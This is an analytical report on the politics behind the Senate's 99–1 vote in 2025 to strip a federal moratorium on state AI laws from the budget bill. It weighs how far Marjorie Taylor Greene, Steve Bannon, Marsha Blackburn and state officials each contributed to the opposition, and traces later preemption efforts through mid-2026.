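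Few of the 52 Republicans who voted yes had publicly opposed the moratorium. Hawley, Paul, Blackburn, Collins and Murkowski had spoken against it or put their names on the strike amendment. Johnson had also objected, and MultiState's *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* listed Rick Scott of Florida and John Cornyn of Texas among senators who had raised concerns. Some of the other 44 may have had private doubts, but most were probably following a result that others had already decided.

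Cruz proposed a voice vote, saying that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter." If Blackburn had agreed, the Senate would have removed the moratorium without a count, and there would be no 99–1 result to cite as a measure of the opposition.

Republican leaders also had to protect the more important vote on the whole bill. The Senate passed it 51–50 at 12:02 p.m., with Vance breaking the tie after Collins, Paul and Tillis voted no. One more Republican defection would have defeated it. Neither Blackburn nor Hawley seems to have threatened to vote against the bill over AI, but leaders had little reason to antagonize them for a clause that had already lost majority support.

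Tillis's lone vote against removing the moratorium is weak evidence that he supported it. Mowshowitz wrote that Tillis was voting against all amendments on principle. Tillis did vote no on several others that night, including Mike Lee's proposal to end wind and solar tax credits and Bernie Sanders's to expand Medicare. But a few hours earlier he had joined every other Republican in voting to waive budget rules for an amendment on teachers, so he may have made exceptions.

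The 99 votes also removed the original ten-year moratorium, because the Senate never adopted Amendment 2602, which would have replaced it with a five-year one. The log in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2602 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) lists only the amendment's filing on June 29 and its proposal and withdrawal on July 1. A senator could have accepted a five-year pause with exemptions and still voted to delete a ten-year pause without them. Cruz's claim that the compromise would have passed "easily" is doubtful, since he had only about 51 votes to 49 in Monday morning's count.

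### What changed Blackburn's mind?

Bannon and Davis say they persuaded Blackburn to abandon the compromise. The best evidence is that Bannon announced her decision about two hours before she did. He told Nguyen that he had just been on the phone with her. That supports his claim to have been in close contact with her, but she could have made up her mind for other reasons and then told him.

Bannon and Davis also had support from people outside their movement. Jason Van Beek, who heads government affairs for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, told Nguyen that events "basically went down" as the two men described them. His willingness to credit them carries some weight because he had some reason to claim the victory for groups like his own. But he was endorsing their account and sent Nguyen an episode of Bannon's show to support it, so he is less useful as an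 independent witness. The lobbyists who blamed the two men had followed the votes closely, but they were not in Blackburn's office when she decided.

Blackburn's spokesperson, Audrey Cook, disputed that Bannon had persuaded the senator to leave the deal. Blackburn's office had not initially responded to Nguyen's questions, and the denial was added to Nguyen's article on July 11. Blackburn had an interest in denying Bannon's influence, since few senators want to look as if a podcaster controls their vote, but Bannon had just as strong an interest in appearing to have it.

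Transformer gave more credit to the LawAI analysis, which advocacy groups circulated to Senate leaders on Monday. By its account, Blackburn was willing to compromise while she believed the deal protected children and artists, but backed out when she learned it might not. Axios also reported that groups "jumped on" the supposed loophole before she withdrew.

This fits Blackburn's own explanation best. In a statement to Axios on Monday evening, she called the language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. Her criticism of the wording was new, but the second reason cannot explain why she changed her mind, because Congress had not passed that act when she accepted the deal on Sunday.

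The two explanations also overlap. Bannon and Davis were attacking a "semi-truck sized" loophole that would harm children and content creators, according to Cantwell's collection of statements. Their complaint closely matched LawAI's, although it is not clear whether they took it from there. The flaw gave Blackburn a reason to withdraw that had nothing to do with Bannon, but his audience made it politically riskier for her to ignore. Criticism of the flaw and pressure from Bannon reached her within hours of each other, so it is hard to say whether either alone would have been enough.

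Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that Blackburn had frozen whatever momentum the Kids Online Safety Act had left by breaking the deal. Lobbyists who lost the fight may exaggerate the damage, but if Blackburn had made the deal partly to win Cruz's help, she must have known she was risking that help by leaving.

Bannon's campaign is a less convincing explanation for Collins's vote. She was a moderate who later voted against Trump's whole bill, and nobody has reported that *War Room* viewers influenced her.

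### Where was Greene?

None of these accounts of June 30 and July 1 describes Greene as a participant. Nguyen mentions her as a possible obstacle in the House, and AP quotes only her earlier post on X. Woolf includes her in the broad coalition against the moratorium but not in the final negotiations. Transformer does not mention her. Axios mentions her only when discussing what would happen next in the House, where advocates were already asking Republicans to keep the clause out.

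Blackburn came closer than any other senator to referring to Greene. Just before the vote, she regretted that she and Cruz had not found a compromise that would protect governors, state legislators, attorneys general "and, of course, House Members who have expressed concern over this language." Greene was the best-known House Republican who fit that description, so Blackburn may well have had her in mind. But Blackburn named no one and did not mention that any House members might vote against the bill.

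## Would the opposition have existed without Greene?

Much of the opposition existed before Greene joined it. By June 3, 2025, when she posted that she had overlooked the moratorium, 40 attorneys general and two Republican senators had already publicly opposed it, so The Dispatch's description of her as the first significant Republican opponent is accurate only for the House.

It is harder to tell whether the people who spoke up after Greene would have opposed the moratorium without her, because they could have followed her lead without admitting it. The best evidence is what each of them stood to lose and whom they credited.

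### Opponents before June 3

The attorneys general wrote to Congress on May 16, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Coalition Urging Congress to Oppose Efforts* (2025). That was five days after House committee staff published the clause and six days before the House voted on it. Even if all 22 Democratic state attorneys general at the time signed, along with those of the District of Columbia and all five territories, at least 12 of the 40 signers were Republican state attorneys general.

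One of the Republican attorneys general was Alan Wilson of South Carolina. The Washington Examiner's *Ban on AI regulations tucked into ‘big, beautiful bill’ could be deleted* (2025) quoted him in late May complaining of "federal overreach" and saying Congress wanted to tie the states' hands instead of offering solutions. Attorneys general had an obvious interest, since the moratorium would have stopped their offices from enforcing state AI laws.

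Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri made the states' rights argument about two weeks before Greene did. He told Business Insider that "just as a matter of federalism" states should be able to try different rules, and Tech Oversight (2025) was circulating the remark by May 19. After the House vote, he promised to do everything he could to kill the provision, citing people's right to protect their personal data and artists' right to protect their work (NOTUS, *Hawley Says He’ll ‘Do Everything I Can to Kill’ the AI Provision*).

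Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee objected to the moratorium within a day of the House vote, at a hearing on a bill against unauthorized AI copies of people's voices and likenesses. She wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act but did not object to preemption itself. IAPP reported her view that Congress should not impose a moratorium until it had passed a preemptive law.

But two senators were a small part of a Republican majority of 53. Most of the Republican senators NOTUS asked in May liked the moratorium's aims, and their doubts were mainly about the Byrd rule. Greene could not have started the Republican opposition in the Senate, but she could have helped it grow.

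### The legislators' letter

On the day of Greene's post, 260 state legislators from all 50 states asked Congress to drop the clause. MLex's *State lawmakers urge US Congress to reject AI preemption* (2025) is time-stamped 15:11 GMT (11:11 a.m. in Washington). Collecting 260 signatures from 50 states takes longer than a morning, so the organizers must have started before she posted.

The letter's signers were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, MacKenzie's announcement for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The lead Republican was Brandon Guffey, who chairs an AI subcommittee in the South Carolina House. MacKenzie presented the letter as a successor to the attorneys general's letter and did not mention Greene.

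The legislators wrote that the moratorium would "cut short democratic discussion of AI policy in the states." The National Law Review's *State Lawmakers Oppose Proposed 10 Year Freeze on AI Laws + Regulations* (2025) also quotes their list of laws at risk, which covered medical patients, artists and the government's purchases of AI. ARI, an advocacy group, coordinated the letter, so the number of signatures partly reflects how well it can organize. Still, ARI had found 130 Republicans willing to sign before any House Republican as prominent as Greene had objected.

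One Democrat, Connecticut state senator James Maroney, did make use of Greene. He had spent the year on an AI bill that passed the state Senate but never reached the state House floor. On June 4, Connecticut Senate Democrats published *Even MTG Agrees* (2025), which presented her post as unlikely support for his work. Maroney already held his position, but Greene gave him a better argument for it.

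### Republicans in Congress after her post

By June 6, Hawley's office had confirmed that he was planning an amendment with Democrats to remove the provision, Roll Call reported. This was within three days of Greene's post, but also just after Cruz published a version designed to survive the Byrd rule. If the parliamentarian was less likely to remove the moratorium, opponents needed a floor vote. Hawley had already promised to fight the moratorium, so Cruz's rewrite explains the amendment well enough.

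By June 12 he was working on it with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Rand Paul of Kentucky had come out against the moratorium. Paul said he generally disliked "the federal government telling the states what to do," according to Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025). That is a familiar position for a libertarian, and Paul hardly needed Greene to reach it.

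Greene more plausibly influenced the House Freedom Caucus. Axios (2025) reported that caucus conservatives wrote to the Senate in June asking it to remove the provision. They argued that Congress was still "actively investigating" AI and did not fully understand it, which resembles Greene's point that nobody knew what AI would do in ten years. The letter came shortly after her threat, from members who had mostly voted for the clause in May. Greene had also once belonged to the caucus. The timing and the argument are consistent with her having prompted the letter, but none of this proves that she did.

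The letter also makes talk of a Freedom Caucus rebellion harder to dismiss. But asking senators to remove a clause is a much milder step than threatening to defeat the bill over it, which the caucus chairman, Andy Harris, told Caldwell nobody would do.

The outcome in the Senate was still uncertain almost three weeks after Greene's post. On June 23, Hawley told NOTUS he did not know whether enough Republicans would support his amendment. Markwayne Mullin of Oklahoma said he hadn't paid attention to the moratorium because he had been focused on his own part of the bill. Two days later, Blackburn, Hawley and Paul wrote to Majority Leader John Thune asking him to drop the moratorium, according to PYMNTS's *Opposition To Proposed 10-year Ban On State AI Regs Growing More Intense* (2025). Jim Banks of Indiana was "torn," and John Curtis of Utah disliked federal restrictions on states but had not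 decided. Thune still expected some version to stay in the bill.

### States with laws to protect

The Heritage Foundation, an influential conservative think tank, published its case against the moratorium on June 9. In *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers*, Cochrane (2025) was most concerned that the phrase "automated decision systems" could cover the software that chooses what people see on TikTok or Instagram. At least 12 states had passed laws requiring parental consent or age checks on such platforms, and companies might have used the moratorium to escape them.

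Cochrane cited the attorneys general, not Greene, and disagreed with her about what should happen next. He wanted a narrower preemption, in which Congress would block state laws modeled on California's and Colorado's but leave most others alone. Greene's states' rights argument would protect a Colorado law as much as a Georgia one.

Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, joined Blackburn, Cantwell and Washington's Democratic attorney general, Nick Brown, at a press conference on June 18. The Senate Commerce Committee's transcript, *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025), does not mention Greene. Besides the ELVIS Act, Skrmetti raised ordinary consumer protection cases, citing allegations that meat producers and landlords had used AI to coordinate prices. He said states could argue that general laws still applied to such conduct, but companies would argue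 that the moratorium protected any product with an AI component. Brown expected Washington to lose its laws against deepfakes of political candidates and fabricated sexual images.

Texas Governor Greg Abbott had just signed a broad AI law when Republican state senator Angela Paxton heard about the moratorium. She told Woolf she remembered thinking, "Wait a minute, we just passed important legislation." The legislature had adjourned and would not meet in regular session again for two years, so she could not have repaired the damage quickly.

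Paxton said she discovered the moratorium in late June or early July, and The Texas Tribune (2025) quoted her objections on June 27. So she had gone about three weeks without hearing of it, despite the attention Greene had drawn to it. On June 30 she wrote to Cruz and John Cornyn, the state's other senator, asking them to remove it. The Dallas Express (2025) noted a possible political motive, since her husband, Ken Paxton, was challenging Cornyn in the Republican primary. But her letter was about the Texas law and did not mention the race.

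Eight Republican state legislators made similar arguments at an ARI press conference on June 26. Guffey said that if the moratorium passed, he would pass AI regulations "just to challenge it in court," according to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, a press secretary in Trump's first term, called for the moratorium's removal the same day.

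On June 27, Sanders and 16 other Republican governors (2025) wrote to Thune and Speaker Mike Johnson. They praised the rest of the bill and said they shared Trump's goal of American AI dominance, but could not support a provision that stopped states from protecting their citizens. Sanders had a direct stake because she had signed laws that year on AI and intellectual property, the use of people's likenesses, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, as noted in *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress* from the Arkansas Governor's Office. Bill Lee of Tennessee and Spencer Cox of Utah, whose states also had AI laws, signed the letter, but Abbott did not.

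Greene's own governor, Brian Kemp of Georgia, also signed the letter. The governors complained that Congress was "burying" the provision without a proper public debate, much as Greene had complained of people sneaking it in. They did not mention her, but this is only weak evidence against her influence, because governors hoping to persuade congressional leaders might have avoided naming a member who was threatening to sink the bill. The governors' wish to keep their laws is a more convincing reason for the letter than her post.

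When the Senate removed the moratorium, Sanders credited Blackburn with "leading the charge." *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) gave much of the credit to weeks of criticism from governors and other state officials in both parties.

### What voters thought

The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposed the moratorium, commissioned a YouGov poll of 763 people who had voted in 2024. On June 18, YouGov asked them whether they supported or opposed Congress passing a law that would "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years." The institute's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reported 55 percent opposed, 18 percent in favor and 27 percent unsure. Among Trump voters, 44 percent were opposed, about twice the share in favor. Among Harris voters, 65 percent were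 opposed.

The question's wording matters more than the sampling error, which is about four points for a poll this size, far smaller than the gap. The question included no arguments for either side and described the flat House ban, although by then the Senate version was a condition on broadband money. With more than a quarter of voters unsure, a question that mentioned China or the cost of 50 sets of rules might have produced a closer result.

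The poll shows that a Republican could oppose the moratorium without much risk of angering Trump's voters. The institute did not ask the question before June 3, so the poll cannot show whether Greene changed any minds.

### The attempts after July 2025

If Republican resistance had depended on Greene, it should have weakened after she left office. But preemption came back while she was still there. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said in November 2025 that party leaders wanted to put preemption in the annual defense bill. This time Trump supported it publicly, writing that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes."

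Greene, Hawley and Sanders spoke out against the plan. So did 36 attorneys general in a November 25 letter, announced in the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). A second YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies found 57 percent of voters against adding preemption to a military spending bill and 19 percent in favor, almost the same as in June. Fox News reported that Hawley, Blackburn and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin welcomed leaders' decision to leave the provision out of the defense bill.

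Greene announced on November 21, after a public break with Trump, that she would resign, and she left Congress on January 5, 2026. She was therefore still in office during the defense bill fight, which shows that opponents could resist Trump when he openly took the other side, but not that they could do it without her. The fight is also a weaker test of Republicans than the budget bill, because the defense bill did not go through reconciliation, so Democrats could have blocked preemption by themselves.

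Trump turned to an executive order in December. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, quotes the order's aim of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (WLF, 2026). A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the draft Quinlan described relied on a task force to sue states and on restricting federal money for states with "onerous" AI laws.

The first clear Republican resistance after Greene's departure came from state lawmakers. In early 2026 the White House told Republican lawmakers in Utah that their bill requiring leading AI companies to publish safety plans was "unfixable," the Institute for Family Studies reported. On March 3 a group of 51 state legislators sent the White House a letter defending state AI laws on conservative grounds. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which publicized the letter, described the signers as Republicans.

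In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had defended the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Unlike the moratorium, it would create national rules for AI, but it would also broadly bar states from regulating how companies develop AI models. State legislators again organized in opposition, and 203 signed a letter, according to Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*. Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the effort with Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican who had spoken at ARI's press conference a year earlier. ARI helped with this letter as well.

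These campaigns did not need Greene, but they are imperfect evidence about June 2025. By 2026 the opponents could cite the 99–1 vote and had experience working together, and she may have contributed to both. The stronger evidence is that ARI and Blessing were working with state legislators in both years, and neither depended on her for access to them.

Opponents in Congress became more willing to negotiate. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Blackburn was leading talks with the White House on a package that would override some state AI laws in return for support for the Kids Online Safety Act and other technology bills. This was fairly close to her original position, since in May 2025 she had objected to blocking state laws before Congress had passed its own, and the package was supposed to do both at once. Greene had taken a harder line, refusing to trade state power for a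 federal bill she had not read, but by 2026 she no longer had a vote. As of June 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting state regulation of AI.
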